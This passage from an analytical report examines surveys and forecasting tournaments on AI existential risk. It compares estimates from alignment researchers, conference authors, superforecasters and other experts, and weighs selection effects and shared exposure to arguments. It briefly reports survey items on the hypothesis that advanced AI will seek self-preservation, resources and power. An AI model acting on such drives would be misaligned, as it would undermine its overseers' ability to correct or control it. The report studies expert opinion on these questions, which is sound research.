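- A WIRED article about a way to block malicious uses of AI, which served as the baseline because it mentions neither AGI nor existential risk.

Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Their answers moved slightly towards concern after the reading, but Field found no statistically significant effect. Readers of the dramatic scenario responded much like readers of the baseline article.

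He takes this resistance as support for his view that experts hold robust, opposing worldviews, but the experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage. If people's answers before and after reading had a correlation of 0.7, comparing one passage with the baseline would miss any effect smaller than about 0.55 points on the five-point scale more than half the time. A shift of 0.55 points is about a third of the gap between academics and safety researchers on whether the risks are overstated, which would be large for less than five minutes of reading.

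The written comments suggest that some readers understood the argument and rejected it. One objected that trends don't predict the future, noting that Moore's law would eventually require impossibly small transistors if it continued. Learning more vocabulary would probably not have persuaded this reader.

### Knowledge or membership?

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. By contrast, when AI Impacts asked 671 AI researchers in 2023 how far people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", as Grace and colleagues report.

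Knowing a field's vocabulary can be a sign of real knowledge or of belonging to a particular community. Someone who can explain herd immunity will probably give better answers about the danger of a measles outbreak. People who know what a "trine" is are probably more likely than average to believe in astrology, but that isn't evidence for astrology. The correlation between vocabulary and belief could be the same in both cases.

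Some of Field's terms seem to be better signs than others that a researcher belongs to a particular community. "Coherent extrapolated volition" comes from a 2004 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about advanced AI, and a researcher who knows the term well has probably spent time among people who take his warnings seriously. "The alignment problem" is now common enough that knowing it is much weaker evidence of a researcher's social circle.

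People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. Although 63% of Field's respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what the term means. Safety researchers and academics differed by only 0.36 points on this statement, much less than on whether people overstate the risks.

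The AI Impacts survey has similar evidence from a much larger sample. Some respondents read a summary of Russell's argument, including the claim that any sufficiently capable system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources. According to AI Impacts, 86% of the 1,322 people who answered said the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem. Yet median catastrophe estimates in the same survey were only 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and respondents rated "take actions to attain power" the least likely of eleven possible traits of AI systems in 2043. Most of these researchers seem to find the concern reasonable once someone explains it, but still think disaster is unlikely. This is evidence against the idea that they would be alarmed if they knew the literature.

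Better questions could partly separate knowing the concepts from belonging to a social circle that uses them. Field's participants rated their own familiarity. A test that asked them to apply the concepts to a new case would be harder to pass through social contact alone. Adding an invented term to the list would catch people who claim to know terms they don't. Researchers could also study students who met the concepts in a compulsory course, since prior worries could not explain why those students learned the terms. A one-sided reading list could still explain why they came to agree with the concepts.

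## Do alignment researchers give higher estimates than other AI researchers?

Alignment researchers probably give higher catastrophe estimates than other AI researchers, but nobody seems to have asked good samples of both groups the same question. The best evidence is three small surveys of people who work on AI risk, many of whom do policy or strategy rather than alignment. The median estimates in these surveys range from 10% to 30%, compared with 5% to 10% among researchers who publish at AI conferences.

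In an early survey, Müller and Bostrom asked several kinds of researchers the same question. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields gave about a 20% chance of existential catastrophe, while people in ordinary technical research gave about 7%. But hardly anyone did alignment research for a living in 2012, so the gap is mostly between philosophers and engineers.

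### Bensinger's survey of 2021

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts passed the survey on to colleagues who researched long-term AI topics at OpenAI, DeepMind, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the funder Open Philanthropy. Forty-four people (about 38%) answered.

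Both questions were about how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". For losses resulting from humanity doing too little technical safety research, the median estimate was 20% and the mean about 30%. For losses resulting from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, the median was 30% and the mean about 40%.

These are not quite estimates of catastrophe because, as one respondent pointed out, the wording could cover both a ruined world and a future much better than the present that might have been better still. Another respondent put the chance of losses from misbehaving AI at 50%, but said it would be about 15% on a narrower reading. That 35-point difference is larger than the gap between this survey's 30% and the 5% that conference authors gave in 2023.

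Answers differed a lot by employer. On the question about AI systems not doing what people intended, the five respondents who named MIRI as their employer had a median of 70% and a mean of 80%, compared with a median of 26% and a mean of 21% for those who named OpenAI. Leaving out the five MIRI respondents only lowers the overall mean from 40% to about 35%, so they do not account for the high overall result. But 17 people named no employer, and some of them may have worked at MIRI too.

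Bensinger also used the survey to check a prediction he had made in 2017. He had expected at least 80% of safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Oxford and Berkeley centres to assign more than 10% probability to a claim much like his survey question about too little safety research. Of the 19 respondents from these organisations who did technical safety or strategy research, 11 (58%) gave answers above 10%, as did 10 of the 15 (67%) who did technical safety research.

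That leaves one of the four who did only strategy research. Technical researchers look more worried than strategists, but a gap this large in that direction would appear by chance about 18% of the time if the two groups had the same views.

Bensinger thought the recount cast some doubt on his prediction. But at least two of the five technical researchers who fell short had answered exactly 10%. If he had predicted "at least 10%" instead of "more than 10%", at least 12 of the 15 (80%) would have met it.

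He also warned that people's views may have affected whether they replied. If people who would answer 30% or more to the question about AI systems not doing what people intended were twice as likely to reply as the rest, only about a third of those invited held such views, rather than half. Some respondents had probably followed an online debate in which Bensinger stated his prediction, which could have anchored their answers. Some may also have leaned towards his view because they knew he considered the risk high.

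### Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey

A slightly earlier survey of much the same community produced a far lower figure. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, report answers from August 2020. They invited 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied (56%). The respondents were to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then divide the probability among five scenarios and "other":

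- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. The survey called this "Superintelligence", after Nick Bostrom's book.
- Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and humanity dies out or loses all control once they are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
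- Developments in AI make a war between humans much worse.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

The median for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Individual estimates varied widely, and for every scenario, at least one respondent gave 70% or more. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die), even though the instructions were to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

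These percentages describe how a catastrophe would happen, assuming one does. Respondents estimated the likelihood of a catastrophe in a separate question, and one of the survey's organisers gave the results in an online discussion. The median was 10% and the mean was 23%. For a catastrophe within 50 years, the median was 5%.

The 10% is surprisingly low compared with Bensinger's 30%. It covers every route by which AI could ruin the future, including war and misuse, whereas his figure covers only AI systems that don't do what people intended. The median respondent to Clarke and colleagues' survey assigned a combined 50% of the probability of catastrophe to the three scenarios about misaligned AI. Multiplying medians isn't strictly valid, but doing so suggests a typical estimate of around 5% for catastrophe from misaligned AI, about a sixth of what Bensinger found nine months later.

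MIRI staff made up a smaller share of the earlier survey (one of 43 people who named an employer, against five of 27 in Bensinger's). This can explain only part of the difference, because Bensinger's respondents who named another employer still had a median of 26%. The earlier survey also offered a list of percentages, 14 of them below 10%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. The two surveys differ by 20 points even though they covered overlapping groups of specialists, while the lower one is only five points above the 2023 figure for conference authors.

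Clarke and colleagues also found that 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since they began working in the field. This doesn't necessarily mean they had become less worried overall, since they may have come to think that some other disaster would happen first.

### Newer figures

Respondents to both surveys answered before ChatGPT was released. The most recent figures come from a February 2026 poll of people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

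The question did not mention AI, so the answers could include other causes. One respondent thought outright extinction would be fairly hard to bring about and had in mind nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% and considered permanent disempowerment much more likely, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

The attendees included many people who don't do alignment research, and the organisers acknowledged that the sample was self-selected. One critic guessed that the circles the organisers invited people from represent only about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk.

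No comparable poll of staff at the leading AI companies seems to exist. Palisade Research's interviews come closest, but according to Smartmania, only one of the twelve people in the released interviews was from Anthropic, and he had already left.

### Comparison with conference authors

| Population | Year | Question | Response rate | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and governance researchers (Clarke and colleagues) | 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 56% | 10% |
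| People working on long-term AI risk (Bensinger) | 2021 | Future drastically worse because of too little technical safety research | 38% | 20% |
| The same people | 2021 | Future drastically worse because AI systems don't do what deployers intended | 38% | 30% |
| Summit attendees | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, cause not specified | Not published | 25% |
| Conference authors (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 15% | 5% |
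| Conference authors (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, wordings apparently combined | About 10% | 10% |

The 2023 row uses one of the three wordings. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 1,321 people answered that wording.

The Summit figure is 15 points higher than the latest conference figure, but the data can't show how much of that gap, if any, reflects a real difference between specialists and the conference group. The Summit question allowed causes other than AI, which pushes answers up, and it stopped at 2100, which pushes them down. It also came 14 months later, after a period of rapid progress in AI.

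Who takes part may matter even more. At the Harvard event, the audience's median answer before the discussion was between 40% and 60%, higher than in any of the specialist surveys. The question differed a little from the AI Impacts one, and people chose from ranges instead of writing a number. Still, presumably few of them had spent years on alignment, so people interested enough in the topic to attend an event can give very high estimates without that experience. Everyone at the Summit was at least that interested.

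The evidence that alignment researchers give higher estimates is stronger than the evidence for how much higher. All the specialist medians are above the 2023 conference figure, and the small group of safety researchers in Field's survey were also more worried than the other participants. However, the specialists surveyed in 2020 and the conference authors surveyed in December 2024 had the same median, 10%. The two groups' estimates also overlap a great deal. About a quarter of the December 2024 authors appear to have answered 25% or more, at least as high as the median Summit attendee's answer.

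### Disagreement among specialists

Specialists still disagree after years of work on AI risk. Their answers ranged from about 2% to 98% in Bensinger's survey, and from 5% to 95% at the Summit five years later. A quarter of the Summit attendees said 14% or less, while nine of the 59 said 70% or more. These people read many of the same papers and know each other's arguments, so at least some of them must be judging the evidence badly.

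Lists of famous people's estimates make the range look even wider. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, over 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, over 80% for Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, 46% for Paul Christiano and 20% for Yoshua Bengio. The list mixes extinction with other meanings of "doom", and people with extreme estimates are more likely to be included in such lists. The figures also vary between sources. Field gives Yampolskiy's estimate as 99%, which implies a chance of survival ten times higher than 99.9% does. Field contrasts Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, whose estimate is effectively zero, but LeCun does not do alignment research, so this contrast is not evidence of disagreement among alignment researchers.

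Some of the disagreement is about questions that alignment research can't settle. One of Bensinger's respondents, who answered 98% and 96%, expected the people deploying AI not to care whether it was safe. Another gave 20% for losses from too little technical research and 90% for losses from AI systems not doing what people intended, because they thought humanity also needed a major effort on many things besides technical work. An interpretability researcher, who studies what goes on inside AI models, has no special knowledge of whether companies will be careless.

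Specialists can also agree about the danger but disagree about whether people will deal with it in time. In September 2026 Christiano wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Suppose two researchers both put the chance of catastrophe in that situation at 90%. One gives an 80% chance that alignment will improve enough first, and the other gives 20%. Their overall estimates, ignoring other causes, are 18% and 72%.

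Axios adds that inside a lab, an estimate of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. A colleague who is equally unsure might say 30%, and a survey would then show a large gap between two people whose views are nearly the same.

A wider range of experts also show little agreement about which risks deserve the most concern. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, each expert chose the three of 24 risk domains that worried them most for the years up to 2030. Only 26.8% chose the top domain, weapons and cyberattacks, compared with the 12.5% expected for each domain if experts had chosen at random. Most of the harms they considered would be far less severe than extinction.

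### Specialties within alignment, and capabilities researchers

None of these surveys gives separate estimates for people who work on interpretability, on supervising advanced systems or on mathematical theory, so the closest substitute is to compare employers. In 2021 MIRI was known for theory, while safety researchers at OpenAI worked with real models, so the gap between their medians (70% and 26%) could mean that theorists are more pessimistic. But Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, and people who shared his pessimism were presumably more likely to apply there. Five respondents are too few to show which explanation is right.

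Capabilities researchers are just as hard to isolate. Conference authors are a poor stand-in because they include people like Ruth, whose work has little to do with the most advanced general systems. Bensinger's OpenAI figure doesn't isolate them either. His contact there posted the survey in a channel of 85 people but told them to reply only if they worked on long-term AI topics, which would have excluded most people who simply trained models.

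The remaining evidence is testimony. Jacob Coxon worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reports his claim that senior researchers express fears in private that they tone down for the press. He also wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood them well. If he is right, capabilities researchers at the two companies may differ as much from each other as from alignment researchers.

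Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising advanced AI, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Among conference authors, concern does not rise with seniority in this way. Senior staff at Anthropic may be more concerned because they know more about where the technology is heading. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of worries about safety, and those who joined them early probably shared these worries. An anonymous poll of one company's whole technical staff that recorded each person's team and starting date would show whether the pattern is real and whether it holds for the people who train the models.

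## How do AI specialists compare with other experts and skilled forecasters?

AI specialists put the chance of AI-caused extinction far higher than superforecasters do, but not clearly higher than specialists in nuclear or biological risk do. The main evidence is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which all these groups answered the same question. People who study existential risk in general gave the highest median estimate. In this section, "technical engagement" means research specialty. In the XPT, a career studying catastrophic risks was more clearly associated with higher estimates than knowledge of AI was.

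### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. These numbers look swapped, since 88 superforecasters answered the question about AI and extinction.

Karger and colleagues, who organised the tournament, recruited experts by writing to organisations that work on existential risk, university departments and research labs, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. They reviewed the applicants' backgrounds and offered places to those with the most relevant experience. An "AI expert" in the XPT is therefore someone whose work history looked relevant to the organisers. They required no test or minimum number of citations, and the label could fit both an alignment researcher and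 an engineer who had never read a paper on safety.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts and compared their reasoning. Next, the organisers merged expert and superforecaster teams. In the last stage, each merged team read a summary of another team's arguments, and its members could revise their forecasts again. Most of the gap between experts and superforecasters remained after months of argument.

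Participants could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This works for questions that resolve within a few years, but forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward participants. For the long-range questions, the organisers instead rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers. This gave participants a reason to find out what others thought, but much less reason to report their own estimates accurately, because someone who privately believed 20% would lose no money by writing 2%.

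Participants estimated how likely two kinds of AI disaster were. "Extinction" meant that AI causes the human population to fall below 5,000. "Catastrophe" meant that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which could still leave about seven billion survivors. Only the extinction question comes close to measuring catastrophe as this report uses the word.

### Four groups, one question

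Karger and colleagues report these medians for AI-caused extinction by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

Knowledge of AI is unlikely to explain all of the eightfold difference between the median estimates of AI experts and superforecasters. Nuclear and biological specialists have no special knowledge of AI, yet their median is five times the superforecasters'. The AI experts' median is only 1.5 times that of these specialists. On a logarithmic scale, about four-fifths of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts lies between two groups that are both outsiders to AI.

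Even the factor of 1.5 may be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the AI experts' median anywhere from 0.3 to 8 times that of the nuclear and biological experts, so the XPT results are consistent with AI knowledge raising estimates several times over or lowering them. The difference between the general experts' higher median and the AI experts' is just as uncertain. The gaps between the superforecasters and the other groups do look real. The superforecasters' interval overlaps slightly with the AI experts', but by the same rough calculation, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about one time in forty.

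The intervals are probably too narrow because these calculations treat the participants as if they were independent. The participants had spent months in shared teams, where one persuasive member could have changed several people's answers.

General existential-risk experts gave the highest estimates, above the AI experts, which suggests that technical knowledge of AI is not the main thing that raises them. The general experts know less about neural networks, on average, but have presumably spent more time on how a technology could end humanity. This fits the AI Impacts survey, in which researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave slightly higher estimates than those who had not. It also fits the much older survey by Müller and Bostrom that Astral Codex Ten described, in which philosophers of AI and others in speculative fields were more worried than technical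 researchers.

But selection could produce the same pattern, because people who think the risks are negligible seldom make a career of studying them. This also applies, to a lesser extent, to specialists in nuclear or biological risk. Superforecasters were selected for accurate predictions about events such as elections and wars, and that selection did not favour people who were already worried about catastrophe.

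### How far recruitment could explain the gap

The expert groups were small. Answers came from 59 AI, nuclear and biological experts combined, and from only 15 general existential-risk experts. The median of 15 answers is the eighth highest, so if a few different general experts had accepted the invitation, their median could have been below the AI experts' 3% or well above 5%.

The AI experts' interval covers a factor of 20, compared with a factor of four for the nuclear and biological experts. Unless the AI group was much smaller, its members must have disagreed far more than the other experts did. A mixture of safety researchers and ordinary machine learning specialists would produce this kind of spread. In that case, the 3% figure combines the views of two different groups and would have changed with their proportions.

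Recruiting the experts through organisations concerned with existential risk probably raised their estimates. Karger and colleagues report that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many of them regard AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity.

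This difference could have a large effect on the experts' median estimate. Suppose 42 of 100 experts have attended a meetup, and all 42 gave estimates in the upper half. Only eight of the other 58 would then be in the upper half, so about six in seven non-attendees would be below the group's median, and the typical non-attendee's estimate could be far below it. Real attendees surely disagree more, and attending a meetup may be a poor guide to anyone's beliefs, so the actual effect must be smaller. Separate results for attendees and non-attendees within each specialty would show how large the effect is.

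If the experts were also more pessimistic about hazards other than AI, their high estimates for AI would partly reflect a general tendency to expect disaster. The nuclear and biological experts' 2% for AI suggests such a tendency, since AI is outside their field. So do the estimates of human extinction from any cause by 2100, for which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives a median of 6% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters.

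General pessimism doesn't fully explain the gap, though, because experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about catastrophe in general. For a catastrophe from any cause, the experts' median was 20%, about twice the superforecasters' 9%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the AI experts' median was 12%, between five and six times the superforecasters' 2.13%. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, about twice their figure for AI, so they were willing to give sizeable probabilities to mass death but doubted that AI would cause it.

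None of this shows which group was right. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 shorter-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Group medians also don't show how estimates vary within each group. Superforecasters who had followed AI closely before 2022 may have given higher estimates than those who hadn't, and the same could be true of nuclear experts. Comparing members of the same group by their prior knowledge of AI, or by the hours they spent on the AI questions, would hold profession roughly constant and come closer to measuring the effect of knowledge.

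### A larger panel with better recruitment

The institute's newer project avoids some of these problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that has answered surveys roughly every month since June 2025. The first three waves included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

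The team drew up lists of people whom a policymaker might consult, rather than waiting for volunteers. For computer science, it used the most cited authors and researchers with top-rated conference papers. For industry, it looked for contributors to leading models and staff of well-funded AI companies. Economists came from lists of cited authors, conference attendees and an existing panel of prominent economists, and policy specialists came from research institutes. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, with extra prizes for accuracy and well-argued answers. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, nearly three times as long as the AI Impacts survey takes.

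Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists made similar forecasts about AI progress. Murphy and colleagues took 68 forecasts for which a higher or lower number clearly means more AI progress, such as the share of working hours in which people will use AI. They compared every pair of specialties on each forecast, and 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20. Many of the 68 forecasts are for the same question at different dates or levels of confidence, so a single real disagreement could easily account for the other 12.

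The panel could still have missed modest differences between specialties. With about 70 people in each, a comparison has only an even chance of detecting a gap of a third of a standard deviation. But a gap that size would be little help in deciding whom to believe, because experts within each specialty disagree by much more. For example, a quarter of all experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less.

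These questions were about progress and adoption, so the answers can't show whether computer scientists and economists agree about catastrophe. They do suggest that if AI specialists turn out to be more worried than economists, it probably won't be because they expect the technology to advance much faster.

Superforecasters differed from the experts a little more than the specialties differed from one another. They predicted less progress than the experts in 26% of the forecasts and more in 4%, with no detectable difference in the rest. The median superforecaster expected self-driving cars to provide 8% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, compared with 20% for the median expert. But superforecasters were more optimistic than the experts about new drugs.

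The panel overrepresents people with ties to effective altruism, who made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues deliberately defined such ties broadly, to include anyone who works on AI safety or whose employer has received money from funders in the movement. When they gave these respondents less weight, to match their share of the invitations, the overall results hardly changed. That is reassuring about forecasts of progress, but estimates of catastrophe could be more sensitive to the weighting, since the movement's members are most likely to differ from everyone else on that subject.

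Staff of the leading AI companies were underrepresented, making up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of the respondents. Of the 76 industry experts, 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The industry group is therefore a poor guide to what people who train the most advanced models think.

### The panel on severe outcomes

The panel turned to severe risks in its ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results. The catastrophe question uses the same 10% threshold as the XPT, and respondents answered it for two imagined futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks. The experts' medians for a catastrophe caused by AI were:

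| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute has not broken these medians down by specialty, so they do not show whether the panel's computer scientists are more worried than its economists.

The medians do allow a rough comparison with the XPT. In 2025 the average expert on the panel gave the slow scenario a 28% chance and the rapid one 23%, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario in between. If the chance of catastrophe by 2100 under moderate progress is somewhere from 2% to 10%, then

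0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × (2% to 10%) + 0.23 × 10% = about 4% to 8%.

This range mixes averages with medians, and the scenario probabilities are a year older than the risk estimates, so it is only a guide. It falls between the XPT estimates, where superforecasters gave 2.13% and AI experts gave 12%. More than half of the panel are economists and policy specialists, and it relied less on existential-risk organisations to recruit members, so one would expect a lower figure than the XPT's AI experts gave. But the two studies are four years apart, and rapid AI progress in that time may have changed everyone's estimates.

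The assumed pace of AI progress matters about as much as the group a person belongs to. The experts' median estimate of the risk by 2100 is five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress, and the nuclear and biological experts' median in the XPT was also about five times the superforecasters'. An economist who thinks rapid progress is likely could therefore easily be more worried than a computer scientist who doesn't.

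The groups rank differently for smaller disasters. The institute asked for the chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Respondents most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Superforecasters therefore do not dismiss harm from AI in general, although these figures are not estimates of catastrophe.

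Together with the XPT, these answers suggest that superforecasters and AI experts disagree mostly about whether harm from AI would grow from a serious accident into a global disaster, and much less about whether such a disaster would cause extinction. Superforecasters are at least as likely as experts to expect an AI accident that kills 50 people, but in 2022 they were far less likely to expect a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives fairly similar results, 18% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts, though a ratio of medians is a crude measure.

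The reasoning in some of the written answers to the 2026 survey depends on this step. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about what would happen after the first serious incidents. Some expected those incidents to lead to protective rules before anything could kill 10% of humanity.

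## Which patterns would show expertise, and which selection or shared arguments?

"Engagement" here mostly means working on alignment and spending time thinking about the risks, since these measures are most clearly associated with higher catastrophe estimates. Higher estimates among engaged people are weak evidence of expertise, because selection and exposure to the same arguments would also produce them. Better evidence would come from people who were assigned to study the risks, from accuracy on questions that have resolved, and from agreement among people who came to the subject in different ways.

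### The accounts as diagrams

The possible links between engagement and catastrophe estimates differ in where the arrows go:

- Learning: engagement → evidence → estimate
- Selection: estimate → engagement
- Shared exposure: engagement → the same few arguments → estimate
- Third factor: engagement ← age, region or employer → estimate

If selection explains the correlation, people's estimates of catastrophe influence which jobs they take. Someone who trains models to write code and moves to an alignment team for the salary would then keep the same estimate. If a third factor explains the correlation, engagement and estimates don't affect each other, so the gap between more and less engaged people should disappear among people of the same age, region and employer.

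Learning and shared exposure are harder to tell apart because in both, Wanjiru changes her mind because of something she reads or sees. They differ in how much separate evidence the group has.

### What each account predicts

| Test | Learning | Selection | Shared exposure | Third factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change within a person | Estimate moves after engaging, up or down | Little change | Estimate moves towards the group's | Little change |
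| Convergence with study | People who start high and low end up closer | None, unless dissenters leave | Closer within each community | None |
| People assigned to study | Move as much as volunteers do | Don't move | Move the way the reading list leans | Don't move |
| Accuracy on resolved questions | Better than other people's | No better | No better, with errors in common | No better |
| Stability under rewording | Fairly stable | No clear prediction | Stable for familiar questions | No clear prediction |
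| Agreement across separate routes | Yes | No, if some came for unrelated reasons | No, if they read different things | Only if they share the factor |

Assigning people to study AI is the best test for selection, because they can't have chosen the subject out of worry. It does little to separate learning from shared exposure, since a one-sided reading list would also shift students' estimates. Forecasting accuracy is more useful for that, because people who have only absorbed a common set of arguments have no obvious advantage in predicting when a model will pass a given test. But someone could be good at predicting test scores and still be bad at judging what happens when the systems become dangerous.

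The rewording test is the weakest of the six. If a researcher's answer changes with the wording, she probably has no settled estimate, but people with real knowledge are prone to framing effects too. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, describes experiments in which Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers with advanced degrees whether using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than killing as a side effect. The philosophers were less likely to say it was worse if they had first read about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley than if they had first read about flipping a switch. Although they had surely met the principle before, the order of the cases affected their answers, even when the experimenters encouraged them to reflect.

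It matters whether people reached a view by separate routes, because agreement within a community can come from its teachers. De Cruz recounts the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that most Oxford graduate students of his generation accepted the distinction between analytic truths (true by meaning alone) and synthetic ones, while most Harvard students tended to reject it. A poll of Oxford alone would have found a strong consensus. The gap in risk estimates between Machine Intelligence Research Institute and OpenAI staff in Bensinger's 2021 survey may have a similar cause.

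### A gap with no learning in it

Suppose that 400 of a field's 1,000 researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the other 600 put it at 2%, so the mean is 9.2%. Then 10% of the first group and 1% of the second go into alignment. The 46 entrants are 40 people at 20% and six at 2%, and their mean is 17.7%. The other 954 researchers have a mean of 8.8%. In a survey, the alignment researchers' mean estimate would be about twice their colleagues', although nobody has learned anything that changed their estimate. The medians would differ even more, at 20% and 2%.

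A much weaker preference still produces the effect. If worried researchers are only twice as likely as others to enter alignment (2% against 1%), the entrants' mean estimate is 12.3%.

People also leave the field. Suppose the 46 entrants spend five years studying the arguments. Ten of the 40 who entered with estimates of 20% decide that the arguments fail, lower their estimates to 2% and return to ordinary research. Four of the six who entered with estimates of 2% also leave. The mean estimate of the original 46 has fallen from 17.7% to 13.7%, but the 32 who remain have a mean of 18.9%. Anyone who surveyed the alignment field at the start and again at the end would wrongly conclude that study makes people more worried.

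Selection could hold down forecasters' estimates in the same way. A superforecaster who comes to think AI may well kill everyone has a strong reason to leave forecasting for a job in AI safety. She would then be missing from the superforecasters in a tournament like the XPT, which would lower that group's estimates, and she might even take part as an expert, which would raise the experts' estimates.

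Many forecasters would have had to leave to explain the XPT result, though. Suppose a quarter of the 88 superforecasters put the chance of AI-caused extinction above 3%, the AI experts' median, so that 22 were above that figure and 66 below. For the original group to have had a median of 3%, another 44 worried forecasters must have left before the tournament, a third of the original 132. Some certainly moved into AI safety, but a third seems far too many.

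### How many independent judgements?

The earlier formula for discounting shared exposure follows from how errors average out. Suppose each person's estimate has an error with variance v, and the errors of any two people have correlation r. The variance of the average of n estimates is then

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m independent people has variance v / m. Setting the two equal gives the formula, with m as the effective number of independent judgements:

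m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For 50 people whose errors correlate at 0.5, m is 50 / 25.5, or about two. Recruiting more people barely helps, because m can never exceed 1 / r. At this correlation, even 5,000 people are equivalent to slightly fewer than two independent people.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that when sources' errors follow a joint normal distribution, a set of dependent sources is as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. They also derived bounds on the dependent sources' combined precision. When the errors are positively correlated, the value of each extra source can fall very quickly, so polling a few people from outside a community could be more informative than polling another fifty from inside it.

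The result depends heavily on the correlation r. If r were 0.1, the 50 people would count as eight or nine independent judgements instead of two. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, an earlier paper on merging experts' forecasts, also found that dependence strongly affects the combined answer.

Nobody can measure r for catastrophe estimates. Cooke and Kallen, who analyse studies of expert judgement, measure dependence with questions whose answers are known. They score each expert 1 for an estimate above the true value and −1 for one below it, then correlate the experts' scores. In one study they examined, all the experts' errors were positively correlated. This method can't be used for estimates of extinction by 2100 because the answer isn't known.

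Correlation between answers doesn't establish a shared error, since people can agree because they are all correct. Nor does disagreement rule one out. The specialists in Bensinger's survey were clearly not all repeating one figure, but their estimates could still be too high or too low by a large shared amount, in addition to their individual differences.

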